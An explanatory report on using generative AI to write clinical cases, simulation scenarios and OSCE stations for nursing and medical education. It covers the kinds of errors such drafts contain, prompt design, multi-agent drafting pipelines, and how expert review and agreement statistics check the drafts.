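# Reliability of Generative AI in Nursing and Health Education: Accuracy of Clinical Content and Required Safeguards

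## What is generative AI used for in health teaching, and what would make it reliable?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images or speech in response to a request. Nursing schools, medical schools and other health programmes use it to write patient cases, simulate patients in conversation, draft care plans and exam questions, give feedback and answer students' questions. The practice spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the tools are large language models, which write by predicting likely next words. Their fluent output is often correct but can be wrong. Errors matter more here than in most subjects because a student who learns a wrong dose from a practice case may later give that dose to a patient.

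### Why nursing schools teach with cases

Nurses spend much of a shift making decisions about patients, such as which symptom matters most, what to measure, and when to call a doctor. Lectures teach the facts behind these decisions but give little practice in making them. In case-based learning, students reason through a patient's story. Some cases present the whole story at once, while unfolding cases reveal it in stages. For example, students might plan care for a man with heart failure on the day he is admitted, and only then learn that by morning he has gained two kilograms and cannot lie flat. They have to make decisions with incomplete information, as they will on a ward.

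In a simulation, students act out a clinical situation with a manikin or a standardized patient, who is a person trained to portray a patient for teaching or examination. The script, called a simulation scenario, sets out the objectives, the changes in the patient's condition, the equipment and a plan for the debriefing, a guided discussion afterwards in which students examine what they did and why. Schools test students in a similar way with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students perform set tasks at timed stations, often with a standardized patient.

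Schools depend on these methods partly because real practice is scarce. Zhai, Yin and Guo (2026), in *The Value, Practical Applications, and Ethical Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that clinical training opportunities are limited and unevenly distributed, and that critical emergencies are sudden and high-risk, so a student on placement may only get to watch one. A class can repeat a simulated emergency until every student has led the response.

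Good cases are slow to write, however. Teachers compile them by hand from long experience, and Zhai and colleagues note that this limits how many cases a school has, how much they vary in difficulty and how often they are updated. Besides a diagnosis and a list of nursing tasks, a case needs the patient's daily functioning, emotional reactions, support at home and treatment preferences, along with some of the uncertainty of a real ward. Every blood result has to be consistent with the diagnosis, the medicines and the other results, and in an unfolding case these details have to stay consistent at each stage.

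In *Comparative Outcomes of ChatGPT Versus Faculty-Facilitated Simulation Design by Medical Students* (Taniguchi, Myers and colleagues, 2026), medical students who designed five scenarios with faculty guidance needed months. Students who used ChatGPT for the same five topics finished each scenario in 37 minutes on average. The difference in working time is probably smaller than it looks, because the months include waits between meetings. A school would also need to add time for experts to check and correct the generated content before students see it.

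### How a language model produces text

Developers build a large language model by adjusting a large mathematical function until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. Given the words "The patient is breathless and her ankles are", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, with a high probability for "swollen" and one near zero for "Tuesday". In practice, it works with fragments of words, called tokens. The program picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Before release, developers also train the model on human ratings and practice tasks so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text.

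No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. When the training text on a topic is plentiful and consistent, as it is for the normal adult pulse, the likely continuation is usually true. The method is less reliable for facts that are rare, changed recently or differ between countries, and its false sentences are as grammatical and confident in tone as its true ones. A hallucination is generated content that sounds plausible but is false or invented, such as a neatly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. Many current systems search the web or work through intermediate steps before they answer, which helps but does not eliminate the problem.

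A prompt is the request a user types. "Write a case about sepsis" is a prompt, but a teacher will get something more usable by specifying three stages, second-year students, an Irish hospital and a patient whose pneumonia worsens overnight. In grounding, the teacher also supplies trusted text, such as a current guideline or a patient record stripped of identifying details, and tells the model to write from it. The source text then contains the right dose, but the model can still leave out a condition or mix the guideline with something from its training. If the guideline is outdated, the case will be too.

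### What teachers and students use it for

Teachers use generative AI mostly to prepare teaching material. A generated case is a patient case for teaching that a generative model drafted, even if people later corrected it. *Rapid review on GenAI in nursing education* (Hinsche, Hasseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which nursing faculty drafted simulation scenarios with ChatGPT. Expert reviewers responded well to the drafts but found that they needed additions and adjustments to be complete and accurate. A medical teacher in the United Arab Emirates, interviewed for *AI Integration in Undergraduate Medical Education* (2026), called ChatGPT "my assistant when writing problem-based cases".

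Nurse educators also use generative AI to plan lessons, write assignments and examinations, develop curricula and evaluate student performance, according to *Nurse educators' experiences and perceptions using generative artificial intelligence*, a review of 13 studies by Henttonen, Christidis and colleagues (2026). Among the Saudi nurse educators in *Embracing AI in academia* (2025), more used ChatGPT to write research papers (55%) than to create assignments (27.5%). Cost is rarely an obstacle. Faculty and staff at Vanderbilt University in the United States tried an internal chatbot for two months in 2024, for tasks including quizzes and study guides, and it cost under two dollars per user per month, according to AONL's *AI shows promise, challenges in nursing education*.

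A virtual patient is a computer program that plays a patient. Older ones chose among replies a teacher had written. One built on a generative model produces each reply during the conversation, so the student can ask anything, but no teacher can read the answers beforehand. In *AI-assisted virtual patient simulation and communication self-efficacy in healthcare professions students*, for example, Merla (2026) had Italian students practise by talking to ChatGPT in voice mode.

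Students also use the models on their own to explain lectures, prepare for examinations, comment on drafts and help with care plans. A care plan is a nurse's written assessment, diagnoses, goals, interventions and evaluation for one patient, and writing one is a standard exercise in nursing courses. When students work this way, nobody qualified checks the model's answers. A teacher who uses a model to draft a case can recognise a bad one, but a first-year student who asks about potassium often cannot recognise a wrong answer. Automation bias adds to the risk, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when their own knowledge or the evidence should lead them to reject it.

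### How common the use is

Taka, Hasalla and colleagues, in *AI Use, Perceptions, and Perceived Impact Among Nursing Students*, surveyed 279 nursing students at one Albanian university between January and March 2026. Some 84% used generative AI tools, and 45% of those users did so daily. Among users, 92% searched for information with the tools, while only 12% used them to understand clinical cases. The students agreed more strongly that AI's reliability is doubtful than with any other statement about AI in the survey.

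For *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and use in teaching and training healthcare professionals*, Oleribe, Sabado and colleagues (2026) surveyed 559 people at a Californian university from January to March 2025, most of them from its college of health, human services and nursing. They found that 91% of faculty and 81% of students had used generative AI, but fewer than 8% of respondents had received any training in it. British figures are higher but cover undergraduates in every subject. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) surveyed 1,054 students in December 2025 and found that 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work, though only 12% had put generated text directly into an assignment.

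These numbers seem to conflict with a survey that the publisher Wolters Kluwer released in April 2025 with the National League for Nursing, an American association of nurse educators. Of more than 300 nursing faculty and deans, 17% were using generative AI in their programmes. The results probably differ because of how the questions were worded, since many educators who have tried a chatbot once have not built one into a course. Experience also varies by country. Henttonen and colleagues cite a survey of 120 South Korean nurse educators in which over a third had no experience with the technology.

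Usage figures go out of date quickly. *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education* (2026) reports that 13% of responding students in one programme used generative AI daily in 2024 and 57% did in 2025. Graduates will also encounter these tools at work. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,136 practising American nurses had used generative AI for a work task in the past year. However, the researchers recruited the nurses through a commercial online panel, which may over-represent those at ease with technology.

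### What researchers have studied so far

The research has grown quickly, but much of it is opinion. *Patterns, advances, and gaps in using ChatGPT and similar technologies* (Amankwaa, Ekpor and colleagues, July 2025) is a scoping review, which maps a literature without grading its quality. It found 107 papers on generative AI in nursing education from November 2022 to November 2024. Only 31 were empirical, and 57 were commentaries, editorials or letters. ChatGPT featured in 83% of the papers, but 41 of those did not state which version. The rest named GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Students may also use different tools. Of 36 Chinese nursing undergraduates interviewed for *The strengths, weaknesses, opportunities, and threats of generative artificial intelligence* (2025), 92% used the Chinese system DeepSeek and 11% used ChatGPT.

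In their scoping review, Amankwaa and colleagues report that GPT-4 was 88.67% accurate on questions in the style of the NCLEX, the North American licensing examination for nurses, compared with 75.3% for GPT-3.5. In their discussion, they treat this as accuracy in generating questions, but the study behind the GPT-4 figure measured how often the model answered such questions correctly. A model that can pass an examination may still write poor exam questions, with two defensible answers or an obvious correct one.

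*From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education* (Hartin and Baretta, 2026) reviewed 119 papers from the literature up to February 2026. Of these, 64 were empirical, a much higher share than in the earlier review. But 84% framed generative AI mainly as a content-writing tool and a threat to academic honesty, while 35% treated it as a means of teaching (a paper could do both). Hartin and Baretta argue that this focus on cheating leaves students unprepared for wards where algorithms already issue sepsis alerts and fall-risk scores. Only six papers discussed a nurse's responsibility to question or override such a system. Neither review is complete. Amankwaa and colleagues counted 45 papers from 2023 alone, while Hartin and Baretta counted eight from 2022 and 2023 together, so shares and trends depend considerably on how the reviewers searched.

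### Six ways in which content can fail

A generated case can have different kinds of faults, so "inaccurate" is too imprecise a description. A reviewer who looks for one kind can easily miss another.

| Kind of failure | Nursing example |
|---|---|
| False fact | The case tells the nurse to give concentrated potassium chloride as a rapid injection into a vein, which can stop the heart. |
| Missing information | Students must decide whether to give more morphine, but the case contains no respiratory rate. |
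| Internal contradiction | The history records an amputated left leg, and the examination finds a strong pulse in the left foot. |
| Unrealistic course of illness | A patient in septic shock is well and walking ten minutes after the first antibiotic. |
| Wrong level or country | A case for first-year students in England gives blood glucose in American units and asks them to adjust a ventilator. |
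| Unrepresentative patients | In twenty cases on pressure injuries every patient has light skin, so students never learn how early damage looks on dark skin. |

Checking a drug reference is enough to catch the potassium error. Recognizing what is wrong with the septic patient's recovery takes someone who has nursed such patients, because each sentence in the case may be correct on its own. Missing information is hard to judge because an unfolding case withholds some facts on purpose. An omission is an error only if a nurse at that bedside would have the information. Checking cases one at a time won't reveal a skewed patient group, because each of the twenty patients is believable and the pattern is visible only across the whole set. Hinsche and colleagues raise the same concern about bias in generated patient stories that teachers use to prepare students for simulations.

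### Accuracy, consistency and teaching value

A case free of all six faults could still be useless, or unreliable in another sense. Accuracy means that the content is true, while consistency means that it is the same each time. The program usually picks among likely words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different cases. This variation helps a teacher who wants twenty practice patients, but it is a defect in an OSCE, where two candidates at the same station should face the same patient. Consistent content can also be inaccurate, since a model can produce the same wrong dose every time.

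Reviewers also vary in how they score the same material, and the extent to which their scores match is called inter-rater agreement. In the comparison by Taniguchi and colleagues, three experts rated scenarios on the Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool (SSET), a rating form for scenario quality, without knowing which ones came from ChatGPT. Overall scores did not differ between the ChatGPT scenarios and the others, but the experts agreed poorly with one another in most categories, so the result is weak evidence that the scenarios were equally good.

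Material has teaching value if students learn from it. An accurate case may be so easy that it teaches nothing, and a case with a deliberate mistake may teach students to look for mistakes. Researchers therefore have to compare groups of learners, because they can't judge teaching value from the text alone. Some use a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether something new is not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is a sensible standard for a tool whose main attraction is saving teachers' time. The outcome measured matters as much as the design. Zhai and colleagues caution that most studies of AI-supported case analysis have been short and have recorded immediate results, such as satisfaction or self-rated competence, which may not carry over to the care of real patients.

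## How is a case-based teaching programme built with a generative model?

Teachers who build a case with a generative model still make most of the decisions, including what students should learn, what form the case should take and which clinical sources it should follow. The model writes a draft, often within minutes, and the teachers divide it into stages, correct it and test it with students. A mistake at an early step usually affects every later step.

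### Objectives, learner level and template

Teachers start with what students should be able to do after the case. An objective such as "recognise a low blood glucose and treat it by the ward protocol" determines which findings the case needs and how a teacher can tell whether students succeeded, whereas "understand diabetes" is too vague to guide a draft. The learner level matters as much, because models tend to produce easy material when the prompt doesn't specify it. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies published up to May 2026. Generated material often matched its objectives, but several studies found cases that tested only recall or gave away the answer through leading cues.

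Objectives can also refer to something the model has no information about. In one example from *Accelerating medical education with ChatGPT* (2023), a request for a scenario on a named set of American medical competencies showed that ChatGPT lacked information about them. Current models cover far more, but a school's own module outcomes probably aren't in any model's training data, so the teacher should paste them into the prompt.

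The next step is the template, a list of the parts that a finished case must have. American nursing schools can use the National League for Nursing's *Simulation Design Template* (2023). It covers the patient description, the skills students need beforehand, three or four scenario objectives, equipment, roles and the handover report that students hear at the start. A table then divides the scenario into five-minute steps, each with the patient's words and actions, the expected nursing interventions and the cues that a role player may give. The template ends with debriefing questions.

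*Leveraging the Power of Generative AI in Designing Simulation Scenarios* (Unbound Medicine, 2025) describes how a group of American nurse educators turned this template and the standards of the International Nursing Association for Clinical Simulation and Learning into prompts, which they tried on several AI platforms with different clinical cases. The output became more consistent when they changed the order of the template's sections, but some faults remained. Different platforms gave patients with the same diagnosis identical, stereotyped backgrounds. The drafts also listed irrelevant skills for students to prepare and allotted five minutes to a step that would take students 20 to 30. A nurse who has run simulations still has to judge whether the contents make sense, because the template only ensures that every section is filled.

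### A weak prompt and a strong one

In 2023, the prompt "Create a case scenario" produced a story about a woman's job interview. The errors from vague clinical prompts are harder to notice. Maaz, Palaganas and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to prompt design*, warn that "make a diabetes case" can produce a case with irrelevant liver or kidney disease, or one in which two weeks of dieting brings the diabetes under control. They advise teachers to write clearly, give context, state the goal, specify the output format and apply safeguards such as keeping patient data out of the prompt.

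Here is a weak prompt for a nursing case:

> Write a nursing case about a diabetic patient with low blood sugar.

A stronger prompt for the same case might read:

> Draft an unfolding case for second-year nursing students in England who can measure blood glucose and carry out a structured assessment but have never managed a deteriorating patient. After the case, they should be able to recognise low blood glucose when the symptoms have other possible causes, treat it by the attached hospital protocol, and hand over to a doctor in SBAR format. The patient is Margaret Doyle, 74, a fictional retired bus driver who treats her type 2 diabetes with insulin and had a hip repair two days ago. This morning she had her insulin but ate almost no breakfast. Give her no other long-term conditions. Take every threshold, dose and recheck time from the attached protocol and cite the line. Where the protocol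 has no answer, write "teacher to supply". Use mmol/L. Plan three stages. In stage 1 she is sweaty and irritable, her temperature is 37.8 °C, and she took morphine an hour ago. Put her blood glucose on a separate card, which students receive only if they ask for it. Do not name the problem in stage 1. For each stage, give her vital signs, what she says, what the nurses should do, and what happens if they do nothing. Write only a one-page outline now, and wait for my corrections before you continue.

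The weak prompt doesn't specify the students' level, so the result might suit a first-year reading exercise or an intensive care course. The strong prompt states what the students can already do and three things they should learn. One of these is handing over in SBAR format (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), so the case must include a doctor to call and some background to report. Naming England and the unit of measurement keeps the case from using American glucose values.

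The teacher also describes the patient instead of leaving the model to fill in a typical one. The line about other long-term conditions guards against the stray kidney disease that Maaz and colleagues describe. However, a teacher who specifies every patient may reproduce their own habits, and Maaz and colleagues caution that overly precise prompts can reduce variety. For a set of cases, a teacher could plan the mix of patients first and then prompt for each one.

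The attached protocol supplies the clinical numbers. Asking the model to cite the protocol line for each number makes checking quicker, and asking it to write "teacher to supply" where a value is missing gives it an alternative to inventing one. Neither instruction guarantees a correct draft, because a model can cite the wrong line.

The weak prompt asks for a case about low blood sugar, so the draft may state the diagnosis in its first paragraph. The strong prompt withholds the glucose result and adds a slight fever and a recent dose of morphine, so students also have to consider infection and the painkiller. Whoever runs the simulation needs to know what happens if nobody acts, and a draft can easily omit this. The last instruction lets the teacher fix a bad plot on one page before it is carried into ten. A teacher could also attach a good earlier case as an example, although the new patient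 may resemble the old one too closely. Only six of the 72 studies in the review by Zouakia and colleagues used examples in this way.

### One long prompt or several short ones

Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, tested whether GPT-4o could write a complete examination station from a single prompt. In August 2024, a French medical teacher spent 24 hours expanding a one-line request into a 3,000-word prompt with reference material on sepsis, ordered tasks and examples. The same teacher wrote five stations on matching objectives without the model. Seven trained assessors, who did not know which stations came from the model, judged all five teacher-written stations ready for students but only one of the five generated ones.

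Most of the generated patient situations were realistic. The marking grids were the main weakness, because their items sometimes did not match the patient's data, the actor's instructions or the learning objectives. The model also drew a chest X-ray with an extra rib and no visible pneumonia, though image generation has improved since 2024. A generated station took a median of 24 minutes, including formatting and light proofreading, compared with 54 minutes for one written by hand. At a saving of 29 minutes per station, the teacher would have to generate about 50 stations to recover the 24 hours spent on the prompt, not counting the time needed to repair the four rejected stations.

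Szychowiak and colleagues suspect that the single long prompt was part of the problem, since models use information less consistently as the input grows. The alternative is prompt chaining, where the teacher requests one part at a time and includes each finished part in the next prompt. Fifteen of the 72 reviewed studies did this. *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* (Zouakia, Logak and colleagues, 2026) compared three GPT-4o set-ups and found that the step-by-step one followed its instructions well except, again, in the marking grid. Szychowiak and colleagues therefore suggest that teachers write the grid first and have the model draft a case to fit it.

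Chaining also carries early mistakes forward. If the first part wrongly gives the patient a penicillin allergy, every later part will be consistent with that allergy. A teacher can prevent this by correcting each part before requesting the next, but some systems run the whole chain automatically. At a simulation centre in Novara, Italy, a doctor with basic coding skills built such a system from several AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task with some independence. *From prompt to platform* (Barra, Rodella and colleagues, 2025) describes separate agents for the objectives, the roles and equipment, the patient, the stages and the debriefing. Another agent reviews the result and an editing agent formats it. The educator confirms the brief at the start and checks the scenario at the end.

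The system used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged 4.5 minutes per run over 50 test runs. Barra and colleagues estimate that it cuts development time by 70–80%, but this estimate is preliminary and they report no comparison with scenarios built by hand. They also insist on a thorough expert review after each run, so the reviewing agent does not replace a human reviewer.

### Grounding the draft in a guideline or a patient's account

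Few teams give the model source material for its cases. In 59 of the 72 studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, the model worked from the prompt alone, and only seven studies supplied textbook chapters or guidelines. Several others cited a guideline but did not give it to the model, which had to rely on its training for the numbers.

A case's story can be based on a patient record, just as its treatment is based on a guideline, but real records are difficult to use. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* (2026) lists privacy, de-identification, data governance and the cost of obtaining and standardizing cases among the obstacles. Removing a name may not protect the patient's identity if the record describes a rare disease in a small town.

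*Generative AI adaptive narratives to enhance nursing diagnostic reasoning* (2026) describes how a nurse educator at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain built cases from anonymous interview excerpts in a published study of heart patients. The educator used a GPT-4 model between March and May 2024, in four steps. The model first reproduced each excerpt word for word, then added social and emotional detail without changing its meaning. Next, it wrote several versions that differed in features chosen beforehand, such as health literacy, anxiety or motivation. Finally, it put each version into a standard case format.

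In one original case, a patient had trouble reading the small print on food packaging. In one generated version the words confuse him, in another he has become obsessed with food since his heart trouble, and in a third he is eager to do things right. Each version points to a different nursing diagnosis. The prompts prohibited adding new illnesses or stating diagnostic conclusions, which kept the variation within the original patient's situation. The educator read every version and revised or discarded those with inconsistencies or bias, but no second reviewer checked these decisions.

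### Misleading cues and stages

Real patients have symptoms that fit several diagnoses, so teachers add plausible but misleading cues, called distractors. A useful distractor is true of the patient and fits more than one explanation, like the morphine in the example above. Models produce such cues readily, but a cue can be so weak that nobody considers it or so strong that the wrong diagnosis becomes the better answer. For each distractor, the teacher should identify the finding that eventually rules out the wrong diagnosis and confirm that students can obtain it.

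The teacher then divides the case into stages. According to *Educating Future Nurses to Disrupt Disadvantage* (2026), students should return to their earlier interpretation between stages, look for new priorities and adjust their plan, while the teacher asks them to justify each decision. A stage that adds information without changing any decision only makes the case longer. Generated stages can also reveal the answer too early, or contradict one another when a teacher changes a blood result in stage 1 and overlooks its consequences in stage 3. In a simulation, the draft also has to state what triggers each stage. For example, the patient might deteriorate after five minutes or once a student gives a particular drug.

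### Equipment, debriefing, correction and pilot

The equipment list comes after the stages because the stages determine what students need. A generated list may include a ventilator the school doesn't own and leave out the glucose meter the case depends on. Walking through the script with the list in hand catches both errors. The debriefing plan should also follow from what students do in the case. The National League for Nursing's template sets aside twice the running time for guided reflection, which moves from students' reactions to analysis and then to future practice. Maaz and colleagues consider generated debriefing guides helpful for teachers new to debriefing, but these teachers must still add what they observed during the simulation, because otherwise the questions could apply to any patient.

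It is best to correct the assembled case, since many errors appear only when someone compares its parts. Expert reviewers already know the answer, so a pilot with students at the intended level can reveal problems they may miss, such as a diagnosis that everyone guesses in stage 1 or a case that nobody finishes in time. Of the 72 studies reviewed by Zouakia and colleagues, 56 used expert review, but only 25 included any assessment by or of students. *Using artificial intelligence to create case studies addressing social determinants* (Alexander, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas project in which five master's students in nursing wrote unfolding cases with ChatGPT and the software StudyCrafter. Alexander, Mathews and colleagues are piloting these cases with undergraduates and plan to revise them based on the results. They are surveying students about how their competence has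 changed, which is a weaker test than watching them work through a new case.

### The lead-poisoning module at Chongqing Medical University

The most detailed account of the whole process comes from medical education in China. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine*, built a staged case on lead poisoning at work and taught it during the 2024–25 academic year. The students were undergraduates in clinical medicine, psychiatry and medical laboratory science. The session lasted three class hours of 45 minutes, and the case had four acts:

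| Act | What students learn | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient falls ill | Tiredness, joint pain, abdominal pain and numbness in the right arm, with pallor and constipation as distractors | Define the problem and suggest first explanations |
| 2. Work history and laboratory results | Work in a battery factory, raised lead in blood and urine, and a "lead line", a dark line on the gums | Weigh the evidence and revise the diagnosis |
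| 3. Visit to the workplace | Poor engineering controls, inadequate protective equipment and too much lead in the air | Connect the workplace exposure to the illness |
| 4. Treatment and prevention | Standard treatment and measures to protect workers | Plan care for the patient and changes at the factory |

Pallor and constipation mislead students because they also suggest anaemia from another cause or a bowel disorder. Both are common in lead poisoning, so students do not have to unlearn anything false later. Each act gave only the information its task required, and students had to list questions and propose tests before they received more.

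The team told DeepSeek-V3 to act as an expert in occupational toxicology and to make blood lead levels comply with GBZ 37-2015, the Chinese diagnostic standard for chronic lead poisoning at work. Only teachers could use the model. Students saw only the checked materials, and the teachers prohibited them from using generative AI during class discussions and the case assessment. The team removed identifying details from any clinical records it used and switched off the model's data retention.

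Verification had three stages. Teachers first refined the prompts and generated the script, distractors and patient files. Three specialists in occupational medicine then reviewed the content for clinical accuracy, realistic toxicology and fit with the national licensing examination. Finally, they corrected or regenerated faulty content and recorded the errors. The paper calls the expert review blind, but the three reviewers were also authors of the study, so nobody independent of the project checked the cases or counted the errors.

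Their audit covered 25 drafts: six on lead, six on arsenic, seven on hydrogen sulfide and six on lung disease from dust. All 25 needed correction. The average draft contained the following:

| Recorded by each reviewer | Average per draft |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical values or thresholds | 1.65 |
| Contradictions or implausible events | 2.43 |
| Changes to terminology or wording | 3.12 |
| Time for review and correction | 18.72 minutes |

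The value errors included wrong diagnostic thresholds, laboratory reference ranges and exposure concentrations, despite the instruction to follow national standards. Contradictions were more common, for example between a patient's exposure and the course of the illness, and a teacher who checks only the numbers would miss them. The drafts may contain more errors than the table shows, because each count is an average over three reviewers, who may have noticed different errors. The review time also appears to be an average per reviewer, which would mean that the three reviewers together spent about 56 minutes on each draft. Su and colleagues do not claim to have saved time, because they did not measure how long teachers would need to write such cases themselves.

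### Why the students' results do not isolate the effect of AI

Of the 224 students, 114 received the generated four-act case and 110 a conventional case on the same topic. Each student then analysed a new case alone, and two raters marked the analyses without knowing which group each student was in. The four-act group averaged 88.41 out of 100 and the comparison group 82.51. On the final examination three to four weeks later, the averages were 80.96 and 78.62, a small difference (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 4.33 points). However, the examination covered preventive medicine broadly, and objective questions on lead poisoning made up only 5 of its 100 points.

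The university assigned whole teaching sessions to each group instead of randomizing students. There were only eight sessions, so one lively or well-taught session could have affected many scores. The groups were similar in age and earlier grades, but nobody tested their clinical reasoning beforehand.

Even with randomization, the comparison could not have isolated the effect of AI. The comparison group received a static case with all the information given at the start, while the other group had stages, distractors, structured reasoning tasks and images or audio, all of which teachers can provide without a generative model. Staging alone may explain much of the gain. *Impacts of Unfolding Case-Study Learning on Nursing Students' Performance Outcomes* (Kassabry, Al-Kalaldeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study, from before ChatGPT, in which 162 nursing students taught with unfolding cases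 scored higher on critical thinking than 142 taught with ordinary ones. The Chongqing scores fit this explanation. The four-act group did better at gathering information, forming hypotheses and distinguishing between diagnoses, which the staged format made them practise, but no better at planning treatment.

The Spanish study has a similar flaw. The 23 students given generated versions chose more accurate nursing diagnoses than the 23 given the original account (3.17 against 2.39 out of 4). However, they also had more practice, because they worked through two or three versions while the others had only one.

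Many studies in this area make weak comparisons. The scoping review *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* (Abidi, Almazan and colleagues, March 2026) found 15 relevant publications, mostly small pilots, feasibility studies and non-randomized comparisons with short-term outcomes. In many of them, teachers used the model to play a patient or give feedback, not to write cases. The review excluded studies that covered only nursing. It concludes that generative AI can support case-based learning at the early and intermediate stages of training if teachers supervise it.

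Some of the evidence Abidi and colleagues give for efficiency is weaker than they suggest. They cite a fall from 5.5 to 2.6 hours as a saving in preparation time, but they report in their results that this was the time students took to finish an assignment. They also present the average mark GPT-4o gave, 82.2% against 70.3% from experts, as a sign of equal or better performance. Both were marking the same student work, so the higher figure means that the model marked more generously.

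Su and colleagues propose a better test with three groups, which would use a static case, a staged case written by teachers and a staged case drafted by a model. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of staging, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of having a model draft the case. If the trial also recorded teachers' hours, including time spent on corrections, it could show whether generated cases save time.

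## How are generated cases checked before students see them?

Expert review can range from one colleague's quick reading to several rounds of panel discussion. Zafar, Aboueisha and colleagues (2026), in *Ten tips for utilizing AI to generate high quality OSCE stations*, recommend a series of checks. A subject expert first looks for clinical errors, and the team compares the case with the examination blueprint, which lists the competencies each station must test. A second teacher then reviews the structure and the marking checklist, a small group of students or residents tries the station, and the team analyses the scores after the examination. The advice draws on published research, a discussion among six medical educators and experience with national specialty examinations in the United Arab Emirates. Zafar and colleagues did not measure how many errors each check catches.

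### What each method can find

The methods find different faults, so a case can pass one check and fail another.

| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One expert reads the case | Clinical errors and implausible events in the expert's own field | Errors outside that field, and missing information |
| A panel reads it independently | Errors that only some of the experts would recognise | Errors that all of them overlook |
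| Delphi rounds | Disputes about objectives, difficulty and realism | Small slips in numbers |
| Line-by-line comparison with a guideline | Wrong doses, thresholds and timings | Unrealistic patients, and anything the guideline does not cover |
| Pilot with students | Unclear instructions, poor timing and answers that are too obvious | Clinical errors that students do not know enough to notice |
| A second model as judge | Added or altered facts, if it has a source to compare them with | Omissions, and errors that both models make |

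A single reading takes the least effort of any check, but its quality depends on the reader's specialty. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* cites generated cases in which the findings from gonioscopy, an examination of the drainage angle at the front of the eye, contradicted the patient's swollen cornea. An eye specialist knows that a swollen cornea obscures the view, but a good general nurse might miss the contradiction.

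In an independent panel, several experts read the case without seeing one another's comments, so a senior colleague's early approval cannot discourage the others from objecting. The school then needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can require every reviewer to approve the case or accept a majority, but under a majority rule two out of three reviewers can pass a case even if the third has found a real error.

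Delphi rounds are a slower way to reach agreement. *Construction and validation of a scenario for sedation training* describes a process in which organisers define the problem, choose experts and draft a document. The experts then comment on the draft in rounds, with feedback after each, until they reach consensus. This suits questions of judgement, such as whether second-year students should manage a deteriorating patient alone. It is poorly suited to finding errors such as a misplaced decimal point, because discussion does not help if nobody has noticed the error.

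For a line-by-line check, the reviewer breaks the case into single statements and looks for each one in the guideline. A statement may contradict the guideline, as when a case tells students to recheck blood glucose after 30 minutes and the protocol requires 15. Statements with no match in the guideline may still be right, but someone has to judge them on clinical grounds. The reviewer should then go through the guideline and look for each required step in the case. This second check finds omissions, such as a missing second glucose reading, which the first check can't detect because a missing step leaves no statement to check.

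A pilot tests how the case works in use, and examination scores can later reveal problems that the pilot missed. Zafar and colleagues describe a generated chest pain station with a discrimination index of only 0.18, so it barely separated stronger candidates from weaker ones. Teachers found redundant checklist items and overly generous marking. After they simplified the checklist and clarified the patient's cues, the index rose to 0.36 in the next examination cycle. But a good index does not prove that the clinical content is right, since strong students can also score well on a station that gives marks for an outdated treatment.

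### What the scores measure

Taniguchi and colleagues used the Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool (SSET). *Evaluating AI-Generated Geriatric Case Studies for Interprofessional Education* reports that the tool's developers settled on 20 items in five elements through a modified Delphi process. *Form for planning and elaborating high fidelity simulation scenarios* lists these elements as learning objectives, clinical context, critical actions, patient states, and materials and resources. Reviewers score each item from 1 to 5, and the tool defines three of the five points for each item. Reviewers may skip elements missing from the case. If a team averages only the completed items, a case with no patient states could outscore a complete case whose patient states are mediocre.

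A newer form has had less testing. *Development and validation of Simulation Scenario Quality Instrument (SSQI)* reports that five experts rated the relevance of the form's items, but it leaves agreement between reviewers to future research.

The content validity index is the share of experts who rate an item as relevant, usually by giving it a 3 or 4 on a 4-point scale. If five of six experts do so, the index is 0.83. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.78 from a panel of six or more and full agreement from a smaller one. Small panels can easily reach a perfect score. If each expert approves 80% of items regardless of quality, three experts will all approve a given item 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 26% for six experts. *Training with High Fidelity Simulation in the Care of Patients with Coronavirus* reports a perfect index of 1 for its assessment forms, from panels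 of three experts.

Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two nurses each check the same 100 statements from generated cases. Both accept 90 statements and both reject 2. They disagree about the remaining 8, with each nurse rejecting 4 that the other accepts. Their raw agreement is 92%, which sounds excellent. But each nurse accepts 94 statements, so two people who accepted 94% at random would agree about 88.7% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²). Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

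(0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

On this scale, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.29 is weak. Of the 10 statements that either nurse rejected, both rejected only 2. These 10 matter most in a search for errors.

The intraclass correlation coefficient serves a similar purpose for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases rather than differences between reviewers. If one reviewer gives four cases 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they rank the cases identically, but the coefficient for absolute agreement is only 0.77 because the second reviewer is always a point stricter. The coefficient also drops when all the cases are similar. If one reviewer gives 5, 5, 4 and 5 and the other gives 5, 4, 5 and 5, their scores never differ by more than a point, but the coefficient is below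 zero because they disagree about which case is weakest.

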